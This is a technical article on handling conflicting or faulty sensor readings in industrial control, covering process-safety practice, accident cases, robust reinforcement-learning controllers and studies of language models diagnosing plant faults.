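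One more check can be better than either tripping or ignoring the reading. Suppose someone can read a local pressure gauge within ten minutes, and the gauge is right 99% of the time. If the wait carried no risk, checking first would lower the expected cost from 0.8 to 0.1. But a real overpressure might burst the vessel during the wait. If the chance of that is *d*, waiting adds about 10*d* to the expected cost, so checking first lowers the expected cost only when *d* is below about 6.5%.

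Reducing the load can allow time to check the gauge. Suppose *d* is 10%, so tripping immediately costs less than checking. If cutting the feed costs a tenth as much as a trip and lowers *d* to 2%, cutting the feed and checking the gauge costs about 0.4, half as much as tripping immediately.

Some processes leave no time to find the cause before acting. On 21 January 1997, a hydrocracker reactor overheated at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California. The written procedure required operators to release the pressure and shut down if any reactor temperature exceeded 800 °F (427 °C). The US Environmental Protection Agency's report (EPA, 1998) found that some readings reached that limit, but confusion kept the operators from following the procedure. An outlet pipe, probably hotter than 760 °C, burst and caught fire. The accident killed an operator who was reading a temperature panel at the base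 of the reactor and injured 46 other people. IChemE concludes that a runaway in such a reactor leaves too little time for a reliable human response. It recommends showing every reactor temperature in the control room, so that nobody has to walk to the reactor for a reading.

### Actions that suit both explanations

The water tank from the first section shows how a partial response can help. At 12:15, either the outlet has jammed and the water is at 2.5 metres, or the sensor is drifting and the water is still at 2 metres. The table shows how long the tank has under each explanation if the agent changes only the inflow.

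| Inflow after 12:15 | Outlet jammed: time until overflow | Sensor drifting: time until empty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m³/h (no change) | 45 minutes | Never |
| 10 m³/h | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 8.6 m³/h | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 0 | Never | 60 minutes |

Cutting the inflow to 8.6 cubic metres an hour gives the longest guaranteed time, 105 minutes, without needing a diagnosis. If the tank holds hot caustic, a lower inflow would be better because overflow is worse than a dry pump.

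The table also shows why freezing all outputs, which is itself a choice about the process, can be a poor default for an uncertain agent. Holding is sensible when the process is steady and only the readings disagree, because further adjustments would add confusion. But if the outlet is jammed, holding the inlet open fills the tank.

The agent should tell a person what it has done, which explanations remain and when the tank could overflow or run dry, so that someone can use the extra time to find the cause. It also needs a deadline. If nobody has found the cause by 13:30, for instance, the agent could close the inlet and stop the outlet pump together. That prevents both overflow and dry running, but it interrupts production. Alhazmi likewise recommends an orderly shutdown when no corrective action can keep the process within its limits. An orderly shutdown is gentler than a trip because the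 operator or agent can stop equipment in a suitable order.

### Why the protective system is separate

A safety instrumented system trips at a fixed limit, however plausible a sensor fault might seem. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires plants to keep them sufficiently separate from the ordinary controls.

For example, suppose the tank's level controller and the trip share a transmitter that fails low 0.02 times a year. When it fails, the controller keeps adding water and the trip doesn't act, because both read a low level, so the tank overflows about once in 50 years. Giving the trip a separate sensor, with the 0.5% chance of undetected failure from the earlier voting example, would cut that to once in 10,000 years, provided the two fail independently. If a tenth of the control transmitter's failures came from causes that also disabled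 the separate sensor, the tank would overflow about once in 500 years.

IEC 61511 generally prohibits sharing a device whose failure would both create the hazard and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. It also allows engineers to assume that the ordinary control system reduces the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten at most. An agent that works through the ordinary controls would fall under the same limit, however well it had performed in tests.

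The agent can still read the protective system's sensors for comparison. The connection should carry data only from the protective system to the agent, so that the agent can't change a trip limit or reset a trip. Resets need particular care because they undo the protective system's last response before anyone has confirmed the cause. Under the U.S. Department of Energy guide, staff should follow specific procedures when they reset protective devices.

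### Authorising a bypass

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a sensor, which means stopping it from tripping the plant, while they test or replace it. Under IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a protective device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures provide enough protection in the meantime. One such measure is a person who watches a local gauge and has a working stop button.

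Plants usually require a written request to bypass a protection, giving the reason, the substitute protection and an expiry time. Someone with authority over the unit approves the request, and an indicator in the control room stays on until technicians remove the bypass. Each shift hands the bypass log to the next so the incoming crew knows which protection is missing.

Bypasses need an expiry time because their expected cost grows the longer they stay in place. On the earlier numbers, running the vessel without its overpressure trip has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50, or 5 units a year, if nothing else protects it. A one-week bypass costs about 0.1 units, which is reasonable if it avoids a needless trip while technicians replace a transmitter. A year-long bypass costs as much as five needless trips. At Bhopal, the plant in effect bypassed a tank's temperature alarm with no expiry. It disconnected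 the alarm when it turned off the tank's refrigeration, did not reset the alarm for the higher temperature, and still had no working alarm almost six months later.

With several sensors, the effect of bypassing one depends on how the logic treats it. If the logic treats the bypassed sensor as healthy, the earlier two-out-of-three vote becomes two-out-of-two, and the chance of missing the hazard rises from 0.058% to 1%. If the logic counts the bypassed sensor as a vote to trip, the vote becomes one-out-of-two, which misses about as few hazards as before but causes more needless trips.

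An agent may reasonably request a bypass, but it should not be able to approve or apply one. Otherwise an agent that mistook a real overpressure for a sensor fault could remove the protection against its own mistake.

Approvals can also remain in use after the conditions that justified them have changed. An explosion damaged ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, in 2015 while one of its units was idle for maintenance. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Investigation Report* lists as one key issue that the refinery reused an earlier variance, an approved departure from a procedure, without sufficient hazard analysis. The refinery also lacked safe operating limits and an operating procedure for the situation.

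### When stopping leaves a hazard

When the cause of a problem is unclear, a driverless metro train can usually stop. Alhazmi notes that regulators certify unattended trains because they can fall back on a safe halt. Many industrial processes have no equivalent, because heat and reactive chemicals remain after production stops. The reactor at Three Mile Island had already shut down when heat from radioactive decay melted its core.

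Bhopal's methyl isocyanate unit had been shut down for almost six weeks before the release, but the danger was in the storage tank, where the liquid was at roughly 15 to 20 °C instead of its usual temperature near 0 °C. Most of the equipment for dealing with a release was also out of use. The flare for burning escaping gas was under maintenance, and the scrubber for neutralising it was on standby. When the supervisor started the scrubber's pumps, the indicator showed no flow. Union Carbide's later investigation suggested that liquid had been flowing, so the crew had a second doubtful instrument to deal with during the emergency.

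Low readings after a shutdown can be misleading too. CSB describes a refinery drum of hot petroleum residue that stood for two days after a power failure. Its temperature sensors correctly showed that the material near the wall had cooled, but staff assumed that all of it had. The core was still hot enough to break down the petroleum and produce a pocket of pressurised oil.

Engineers have to define a safe state for each piece of equipment at each stage of operation. A stirred reactor, for example, may need its feed closed while cooling and stirring continue, because stopping all three could make a runaway reaction more likely. If an agent can order a shutdown, its command should start a sequence that engineers have already tested. That sequence should specify which pumps stay on and which temperatures someone must keep watching.

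## Controllers trained by machine learning

The rules for acting in doubt assume that a person or program weighs the possible explanations for a reading. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such step. Its policy is a function, typically a neural network, that takes the current readings and returns an action.

### What a policy does with a bad reading

Suppose a policy has learned in simulation to close a tank's inlet valve as the level reading rises. Given a reading of 3.2 metres, it closes the valve whether the water is actually at 3.2 metres or at 2. An ordinary control loop would do much the same, but engineers can calculate how that loop will respond to any reading. A neural network is much less predictable outside the conditions it was trained on. If the simulated level always stayed between 1 and 3 metres, a cut wire that reads as minus 1 metre gives the network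 an input unlike any in its training, and it might close the inlet or open it fully.

Sensor errors within the familiar range are harder to notice because the policy treats them as ordinary readings. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) tested a learned controller that keeps a satellite's antenna pointed at the Earth. The controller handled random gyroscope noise of 0.1 degrees a second, but it handled gyroscope drift only once the drift parameter had fallen to 0.0001. These figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but drift accumulates while noise averages out. The paper also tested failures of the satellite's turning torque, in separate experiments.

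### Two mathematical models of a bad sensor

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a controller that cannot see the true state of the system. For the tank, the hidden state *s* could include the water level, the health of the level sensor and the condition of the outlet valve. The controller keeps a belief *b*, which is a probability for each possible state. After taking an action *a* and receiving a reading *y*, it updates the belief:

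*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *Z*(*y* | *s*′) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

*T* is the probability that the system moves from *s* to *s*′, *Z* is the probability of the reading in the new state, and the sum covers every earlier state.

At 12:15 in the original example, a jammed outlet and a drifting sensor explain the rising level reading equally well. If the two faults are equally common, the belief in each is 50%. If the controller then commands the outlet to open far enough to add 4 cubic metres an hour to the outflow, a working valve would lower the water by 3.3 centimetres in five minutes, and a jammed one would change nothing. Suppose the reading scatters by 1 centimetre and any drift continues at a steady rate. If the reading lands where a jam would put it, the odds of a jam become about 260 to 1, and the belief in a jam rises to 99.6%. A policy that acts on beliefs can therefore learn to test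 the plant when the information is worth the disturbance.

This only works if the model includes the right failures and roughly the right probabilities. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers the worst case instead of using probabilities. In its state-adversarial model, the system is in state *s*, but an adversary shows the policy a different state *ν*(*s*), chosen from a permitted set *B*(*s*). The policy chooses an action based on the false state, and the system's response depends on that action and the true state. For the tank, *B*(*s*) might contain every reading within half a metre of the true level.

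They proved that a best policy may not exist in this setting, because protecting one state can mean giving up value in another. In a three-state example, the policy that is best with true readings earns nothing once the adversary swaps the states, while choosing actions at random still earns something. They also proved a limit on the damage:

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest *D*(*s*, *ŝ*).

*D* measures how differently the policy acts in the true state *s* and in a permitted false state *ŝ*, as the largest difference in the probability it assigns to any set of actions. The factor α depends on the largest reward and on how much the controller discounts the future. With a common discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only when *D* is below about 1%.

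Its practical use was to suggest a training penalty for policies that act differently on neighbouring readings. The penalty made several standard algorithms much more robust to deliberately chosen errors. But a penalty taken to its limit would make a policy useless. If the tank's policy had to act identically on any two readings within half a metre of each other, it would do the same at 2.0 metres as at 2.5, at 2.5 as at 3.0, and so on up to the rim. In practice, training balances the penalty against the reward. In several of the test environments, the robust policies also performed better when nobody disturbed the readings.

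Like a sensor fault, the state-adversarial model changes the policy's readings but not the process itself. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with the older robust Markov decision process, in which the readings are true but the system's behaviour changes, as in many process upsets. Researchers have also mostly studied the two separately in experiments.

### Training with simulated sensor failures

The most direct remedy is to disable sensors during training. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for DIII-D, a US tokamak, which is a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The policy must keep the plasma's boundary in a requested shape using 114 magnetic sensors that may fail. At the start of each simulated run, the training program disabled each sensor with 30% probability and replaced its reading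 with its average value. The policy received no list of the disabled sensors.

They then tested it in simulation with 33 sensors disabled, the same ones that were out of service in real DIII-D sessions. The boundary was 4.1 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on exactly that set of failures. Disabling 10% of the sensors in training gave an average error of 5.4 centimetres. Disabling 50% gave 3.9 centimetres, but that policy and one trained with 70% disabled both lost the intended plasma configuration on some shapes.

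Another of their comparisons makes the benefit of disabling sensors during training less clear. To test other parts of the design, they trained policies without disabling any sensors, and the full design still had an average error of 4.0 centimetres with the same 33 sensors missing. The conventional controller was also more accurate in a direct comparison in a second simulator, where its error was 1.9 to 2.7 centimetres over three tests and the policy's was 3.4 to 4.5.

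The policy later controlled the real tokamak. Staff there inspect the sensors before each run and tell the system which ones to leave out, so people have already found those faults. In the run with the worst result, the X-point, where the plasma boundary crosses itself, was 6.9 centimetres off target, compared with 1.0 and 2.8 in the two simulators. An undetected fault may explain this error. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the real magnetic readings may have a constant offset. The conventional system's software had been calibrated to correct for such an offset, but the policy had trained only on missing sensors.

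In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot to do six tasks by imitating demonstrations. When the robot had a 10% chance of getting no camera images each time it planned its next movements, its successes fell from 14 out of 30 to 2. Their method estimates during training which kind of sensor the policy relies on most and removes that one, which forces the policy to use the others. With this method, the robot succeeded 15 times out of 30 despite the missing images. After training that removed a randomly chosen sensor instead, the robot failed many tasks even with its cameras working.

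Both experiments removed readings instead of falsifying them, and neither added an upset.

### When robustness becomes deafness

A policy that trains with many false alarms may also learn to ignore true ones. In the previous section's pressure example, a high reading was five times as likely to be true as false. Suppose a simulator instead makes the transmitter fail high in 30% of training runs and creates a real overpressure in 1%. A high reading in training is then thirty times as likely to be false as true.

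| | Odds that a high reading is real | Chance that it is real when the temperature hasn't moved | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real plant | 5 to 1 | 21% | Trip |
| Training runs | 1 to 30 | 0.2% | Keep running |

The costs are unchanged, so tripping is still cheaper when the probability of a real upset is above about 2%. A policy that learned its task perfectly would correctly keep running in the simulator, but would wrongly do the same in the plant. Simulating sensor faults and real upsets at their true rates avoids this, but training would then include very few examples of either. Engineers can instead simulate both often while keeping their true ratio.

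The experiments described here don't measure how much of this insensitivity comes from training. A suitable test would give the same policy a false excursion in some runs and a matching real one in others, then count the wrong responses to each. Studies of learned controllers usually include only real upsets or only sensor faults. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) tested real upsets with working sensors, including weakened and biased actuators, heavier robots and slippery ground. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) also tested real upsets, in this case thrusters that had weakened, died or jammed open. A policy could do well in those studies and in the tokamak tests and still respond wrongly when it has to tell sensor faults from real upsets.

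### Memory and an agent that reboots water tanks

A policy that receives only the current reading cannot detect that a value has been frozen for ten minutes, so many designs add memory. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), simulated agents worked together using sight and sound, with a recurrent network that carries an estimate of the situation from one step to the next. Blanking one agent's sound in half of all steps lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 85.2%. According to the paper, a network without this memory made errors under the same conditions and could not recover. *MEMBOT* (2025) trains the memory separately from the policy so that several tasks can share the memory, and notes that few studies have focused on sensor loss.

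Memory helps most when a signal is obviously missing and nothing else changes. If the tank's level signal disappears for ten minutes, a remembered 2.00 metres is a good substitute as long as inflow matches outflow. But if the outlet jams during the gap, the water rises 33 centimetres and the remembered value doesn't show the rise. Memory helps even less with a constant bias, because the remembered readings contain the same error.

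More history doesn't always help either. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend a small industrial network reproduced in software. An intruder tries to work through three supervisory computers to reach the controllers of two water tanks. The agent can't see the intruder. Every 30 seconds it gets six counts of data packets, then chooses to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and passwords.

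The study compared three policies that received different information. One received the latest set of six counts, another the last four sets, and the third a belief about how far the intruder had got. A particle filter maintained that belief by keeping 500 guesses about the state of the network and updating them with each new set of counts. In simulation, the policy with four sets tended to do worse than the one with a single set. The belief-based policy beat both in all three styles of attack and came close to a policy given complete information.

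Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the controller's belief depends on a model of how the intruder behaves. The model of the packet counts is also simplified. Le and Stadler collected 40,000 periods of traffic over 14 days but estimated that a full model would need about 100 million measurements, so they modeled the counts as depending only on the intruder's current action.

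The agent's penalties show how readily it might interrupt a process. It loses 10 points for each period a tank is tampered with and 3 points for resetting one. A simple rule that resets a tank whenever the expected penalty for tampering exceeds the reset penalty would act once the probability of tampering passed 30%. But the reset penalty is the same whether the tank is steady or about to overflow. Le and Stadler did not include operational safety and plan to add it. They also assumed that the packet counts were accurate, so the agent had to distinguish attacks from normal traffic but not from monitor faults.

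### Learned models that produce residuals

Some reinforcement-learning methods also train a world model, a network that predicts the next readings from the current readings and the action. Engineers can keep it running after training and compare its predictions with the actual readings. The difference is a residual like an observer's, but engineers don't need to write an equation for the process to get it.

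Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, predicted 16 steps ahead and averaged the errors. After they increased gravity by half for a simulated walking robot, the errors grew each time the robot fell. Hitting a real 600-gram drone with a broomstick produced a clear peak in the errors, although ordinary errors were larger and more erratic than in simulation. They stress that the method can detect an abnormal situation but can't interpret it.

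The pattern of errors is a clue to the cause. Increasing gravity tended to produce small errors in many variables. When the gear ratio in a simulated robot arm's elbow was tripled, the largest error was in the elbow's own speed. A faulty speed sensor could produce the same peak, but the gear change also made the ball in the robot's hand bounce against the fingertip sensors. This kind of second effect distinguishes an upset from a sensor fault.

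The error threshold matters as much as the model. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) flags a change when the error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. A slow drift can shift that average and so go undetected. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) adds a second network that estimates whether the machine's dynamics have changed. It defines an anomaly as such a change, so it is not designed to recognise sensor faults.

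*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) comes closest to testing sensor faults and upsets together. It compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulation where a trained policy lands a spacecraft on the moon. The table gives the best detector's score for each kind, which is the probability that an abnormal step gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one from the same point in a run. Guessing would score 0.5.

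| Anomaly | Resembles | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Sensor fault | 0.999 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Sensor fault | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Sensor or data fault | 0.999 |
| Readings shifted and more scattered | Sensor fault or new operating mode | 0.997 |
| Readings up to 10 steps late | Data fault | 0.697 |
| Engine command that sticks | Upset | 0.919 |
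| Movements suddenly larger than normal | Upset | 0.927 |
| The same change, growing gradually | Upset | 0.869 |
| The same change, only when the main engine fires | Upset | 0.636 |

The sensor faults look easier to detect, but each anomaly has its own scale of severity, so the rows are not strictly comparable. A late reading is hard to detect because it was correct a moment earlier. The detectors only flag that something is abnormal, so even a perfect detector would not identify the cause. The experimenters altered the readings after the landing was over, so the policy never acted on a false reading, and the feedback that makes a sensor fault look like an upset could not develop.

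*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a larger study by the same team, covered fifteen detectors and six simulated environments. Its main comparison used three reading faults and a stuck actuator. The best detector combined a model that predicts forwards with one that predicts backwards, and scored 0.958, compared with 0.917 for an ensemble of forward models. A single forward model with the same smoothing and calibration did about as well as the best detector, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that simpler version. At a setting that caught 95% of abnormal steps, the best detector also flagged 12.8% of normal ones, which would mean nearly eight false flags an hour with one reading a minute.

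World models trained on a working plant's records can also reproduce the old controller's behavior instead of the equipment's physical response. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a simulator from a hotel's cooling data. In the records, cooling valves open when rooms are hot, and on some units the simulator linked open valves to hot rooms instead of to the cooling they cause. On 26 of 45 units, it predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rise together in the real data. If a new controller used the valve differently from the old one, residuals from such a model could make a healthy sensor look faulty. Ali and colleagues eventually gave up the simulator and trained on the recorded data directly.

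### Replacing the input or handing over

A separate program can check each reading before a learned component uses it. The hotel system runs such checks on the inputs to a network that forecasts temperatures and learns every five minutes. The checks limit each temperature to a physically possible range and fill in missing readings from the same time of day over the previous three days. They also cap how far one bad reading can change the network. After three sudden jumps of 3.3 to 5.1 °C in the recorded data, the forecasts settled within one, five and nine cycles. A false reading inside the permitted range still passes the checks and affects the network once.

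Those checks protect the forecaster. The policy that sets the cooling valves doesn't yet use the forecasts, and fixed rules limit its output. The valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so going from half open to fully open takes at least 25 minutes. This limit slows a correct response to a real upset as much as a wrong response to a faulty sensor. As of November 2026, the policy was running on 104 units in shadow mode, in which the system records the policy's proposed commands but doesn't carry them out. The work therefore provides no evidence yet of how well the full system controls a building with faulty sensors.

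If too many conditions go outside their limits while the policy is in control, the system automatically disengages it. This rule can miss violations when a sensor is frozen at a normal value. The fallback in the factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied has the same weakness. A handover is more dependable when it relies on separate measurements, as in the robot arm that Parameshwaran and colleagues tested.

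### Limits around working controllers

Cooling systems have the longest public record of learned control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google replaced a 2016 system that only recommended settings to its operators. In the newer system, the local control system verifies each command before carrying it out, according to Packt's *Google gives artificial intelligence full control over cooling its data centers*. This check was one of eight safety mechanisms. Energy savings averaged around 30%. Reports often call the newer system reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source.

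The survey does count *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports live experiments on the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. The controller had two kinds of limit. Limits on its own actions, such as a minimum water temperature setpoint, can be guaranteed because the controller never chooses a forbidden value. Limits on future sensor readings depend on a prediction, so the controller adds a pessimistic margin and rejects any action that might cross the limit. If no action passes, the building's existing controller takes over.

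*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing a forbidden action with the closest permitted one:

*a*(safe) = the permitted *a*′ that minimises ‖*a*′ − *a*‖.

If a policy outputs a valve opening of 95% and the limit is 80%, the valve opens to 80%. The design also tests each candidate policy on a simulated data centre before using it on a real one. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions in a similar way. It exceeded temperature limits far less often than a system whose only safeguard was a reward penalty for exceeding them. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from learned cooling control in one working data centre.

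These limits mainly guard against bad decisions made from good readings. Suppose the tank's controller must keep the predicted level below 3 metres with a margin of 0.2, so it rejects any action predicted to take the level past 2.8. If the sensor reads 1 metre low, the controller can let the water rise to 3.8 metres without breaking a rule. The existing controller wouldn't help, because nothing would trigger the handover and it would read the same sensor. A fixed limit on the inlet valve doesn't depend on the level reading, but because the outlet can jam completely, a limit low enough to prevent every overflow would keep the inlet almost closed. The separate sensor that trips the inlet at 3.5 metres would still stop the water.

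## Language models as judges of conflicting readings

Most learned controllers turn readings into actions without naming a cause. A large language model can name a likely cause for the same readings and explain its choice, without acting on the plant. Most published work stops at diagnosis, although frameworks such as *OperAItor* (2026) are meant to operate a plant as well. In heating and cooling, Neubauer and colleagues found no fault-diagnosis study that had reached even the pilot stage.

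### How plant data reach the model

Software can convert a plant's readings into text in several ways. The table shows four, using the tank at 12:15 in the original example.

| Form | What the model might receive | What the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw series | 2.00, 2.03, 2.07, 2.10 m and so on | Any calculation, so it has to find the trend itself |
| Summary statistics | Average 2.25 m, maximum 2.50 m, rising | The exact order of events |
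| Description | "Level rising steadily and above normal since noon" | Small changes that the writer left out |
| Tool output | "Probable sensor drift" | The readings behind the verdict |

The choice of summary statistics determines which sensor faults a model can detect. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave models four numbers for each of 52 variables in the Tennessee Eastman process: the average distance from normal, the largest distance, the slope, and the change between the early and late parts of the run. A sensor frozen at its usual value would look perfect on three of the four. The only clue would be a largest distance of zero, because a healthy reading strays by nearly three standard deviations at some point in a run of 480 samples. To catch the fault, a model would have to treat too little variation as suspicious.

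A language model that is given tool outputs doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but it also receives the tool's mistakes. Li's *FaultExplainer* describes an early system in which principal component analysis picked the six variables that contributed most to an alarm, and a language model then listed three possible causes. The statistics could identify 11 of 15 Tennessee Eastman disturbances. Of these, GPT-4o found the right cause for six and the reasoning model o1 for nine. But Alcala and Qin showed that contributions can point to healthy sensors, and a model that gets only the top six variables may have no way to detect the error.

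In a newer design, the language model decides which diagnostic programs to run. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) connected several language models to a neural network that diagnoses faults and to an ensemble version that also estimates its uncertainty. They found that calling the tools reliably and handling the uncertainty mattered more than the language model's size.

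### A cooling system with several faults at once

Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, compared giving language models raw data with giving them summary statistics, using a simulated cooling system with nine sensors. The simulation covered ten days and included temporary refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters, some of them overlapping. Every hour, a model received the recent readings and judged whether the latest hour was abnormal. The study used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, both far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

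GPT-4.1-nano did slightly better with summary statistics, reaching an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.79 to 0.81 with raw data. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of abnormal hours that raise an alarm. A simple program that compared each window with past normal data scored 0.85.

The published figures imply that about 73% of the hours were abnormal, so a program that raised an alarm every hour would also score about 0.84. The simple program seems to have done that, and GPT-4.1-nano came close. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that either could recognise a healthy hour.

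Naming the fault was harder. Lee and colleagues tried one prompt that covered all three faults and a separate prompt for each. With separate prompts, GPT-4o found about 95% of the faults, but fewer than half of the faults it reported were present. With the single prompt, it found 71% to 76%, and its precision was about the same. The rule-based program never named a fault correctly.

In one of the false alarms, airflow had risen to 1,000, and compressor power and cooling output had risen with it. The model labeled the hour abnormal, "likely due to a sensor malfunction or an operational fault", but nothing was wrong. Airflow had already reached 1,000 earlier in the data. Three related readings that rise together are also evidence against a single bad sensor, and a cooling system normally behaves this way on hot afternoons.

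Correcting the models afterwards did not help much. In a second experiment, a blocked filter recurred over 20 days, and after each cycle the program added the right answers to the next prompt. Accuracy mostly fell, and most versions kept reporting faults through a long healthy period. GPT-4o with raw data recovered to 100% accuracy during this period but then missed the next real fault. It may have learned only that "normal" had recently been the right answer.

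The simulator can also produce sensor drift, but Lee and colleagues left the task of telling drift from real faults to later work. The dataset in *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) could be used for such a test because it labels both kinds of fault, including a temperature sensor that always reads 5 °F too high and an air damper stuck partly open. The paper's sample explanation for the stuck damper is that its position signal stays at 20% while the command varies. A frozen position sensor on a working damper would produce the same evidence, so the explanation would need another reading, such as mixed-air temperature, to rule that out.

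### Letting the model ask for more data

A model that can request further readings may find that evidence. In *S2S-FDD*, Li and Zhao (2026) compared each sensor's readings with a reconstruction from normal data and had a language model describe any large deviation in at most 100 words. A model then compared the descriptions with records of known faults and could name a fault, ask for another sensor's data, or answer that it was uncertain. Li and Zhao ran each case five times and took a vote.

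The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right in 10 of 13 cases from a test rig at Cranfield University that pumps water, oil and air. Three other reasoning models were right in 7 or 8, and three models without explicit reasoning were right in 3 or 4. With so few cases, the difference between 8 and 10 means little, but the gap between models with and without explicit reasoning is less likely to be chance.

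In one of these cases, the water flow reading fell to zero while the control valve opened wider, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly diagnosed a blocked water line. A dead flow meter would also produce both signs, because the controller opens the valve when the flow reading drops. But the pressure in the rig's vertical pipe fell too, which favoured a blockage because the pressure should fall when less water enters. With a dead meter, the wider valve would have let in more water. The model's answer cites the pressure only to support the blockage and does not mention a failed meter, which was not among the faults that Li and Zhao tested.

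Choosing what to check is a separate skill. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), 12 models diagnosed a simulated appliance by reading its sensors, operating it and proposing causes. Only one model was right more than 60% of the time, and three did little or no better than guessing among the causes not yet ruled out. The three models with openly available weights ran out of time about ten times as often as the others. Writing the state of the test into the prompt reduced these timeouts and made one of the models perform as well as a much better one. An agent that runs tests on a plant could keep its list of remaining causes in ordinary software instead of relying on the model to remember it.

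### A model and a specialist

In many proposed systems, a language model reviews the output of a conventional diagnostic program and makes the final diagnosis. Kim tested whether this improves the diagnosis. The main experiment used seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, 25 from each of six classes. The diagnostic program was a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, which Kim trained on 300 other runs.

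Each model diagnosed each run three times. The first two prompts were identical and contained only the summary of the readings. The third added one sentence with the specialist's diagnosis. Kim repeated the first prompt to measure how often the answer changes by chance, because a changed answer to the third prompt could come from either the advice or the model's ordinary inconsistency.

The models alone were right in 64.67% of cases on average. With the specialist's diagnosis, they were right in 77.43%, but the specialist alone was right in 83.33%. That 5.9-percentage-point gap had a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.0. At least one of the two, the model or the specialist, was right in 92.76% of cases, so a perfect judge choosing between them would have reached that figure.

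Most of the lost accuracy came from ignoring correct advice. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In 99 cases the model's first answer was right and the specialist was wrong, and the specialist's mistake led to a wrong final answer in only 15. In 14 of those 15, the model gave the same wrong label as the specialist, which never happened when the test was repeated without advice.

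Kim also reports the results for healthy runs separately. Combined with the totals, they show that the model and the specialist had opposite weaknesses.

| Source of the diagnosis | Healthy runs recognised | Upsets named correctly | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95.4% | 58.5% | 64.67% |
| Specialist alone | 44.0% | 91.2% | 83.33% |
| Models with the specialist's diagnosis | 90.3% | 74.9% | 77.43% |
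| Perfect choice between the two | 97.7% | 91.8% | 92.76% |

The specialist called 14 of the 25 healthy runs faulty. Of the 99 cases in which only the model was right, 94 were false alarms of this kind. Rejecting the specialist's advice therefore helped on healthy runs but did harm during upsets, where the specialist was nearly always the better judge. A plant that combines the specialist with a model should measure false alarms and missed upsets separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show which one improved.

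The models also behaved differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's correct diagnoses when its own was wrong, but kept only a quarter of its own correct diagnoses when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never switched from a wrong diagnosis to the specialist's correct one, and never gave up a correct diagnosis of its own. It scored 83.3% both with and without advice, the same as the specialist.

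Telling the models to think harder about whom to believe made things worse.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Good advice missed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's diagnosis only | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Plus an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Plus the model's own earlier answer | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

The drop from the first row to the second is small enough to be chance, but the drop to the third is not. Reminding a model of its first answer seems to have made it stick to that answer. Having four of the models reason for longer raised their accuracy by 5.2 points without advice but by only 2.2 points with it, and the smaller gain could also be chance.

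Two features of the design may have exaggerated the problem. The prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the models to discount it. Kim also picked a specialist that disagreed with the models fairly often, because there would otherwise have been little to study. A second specialist, built from decision trees, gave nearly the same result, with 78.2% for the combination and 84.0% for the specialist alone.

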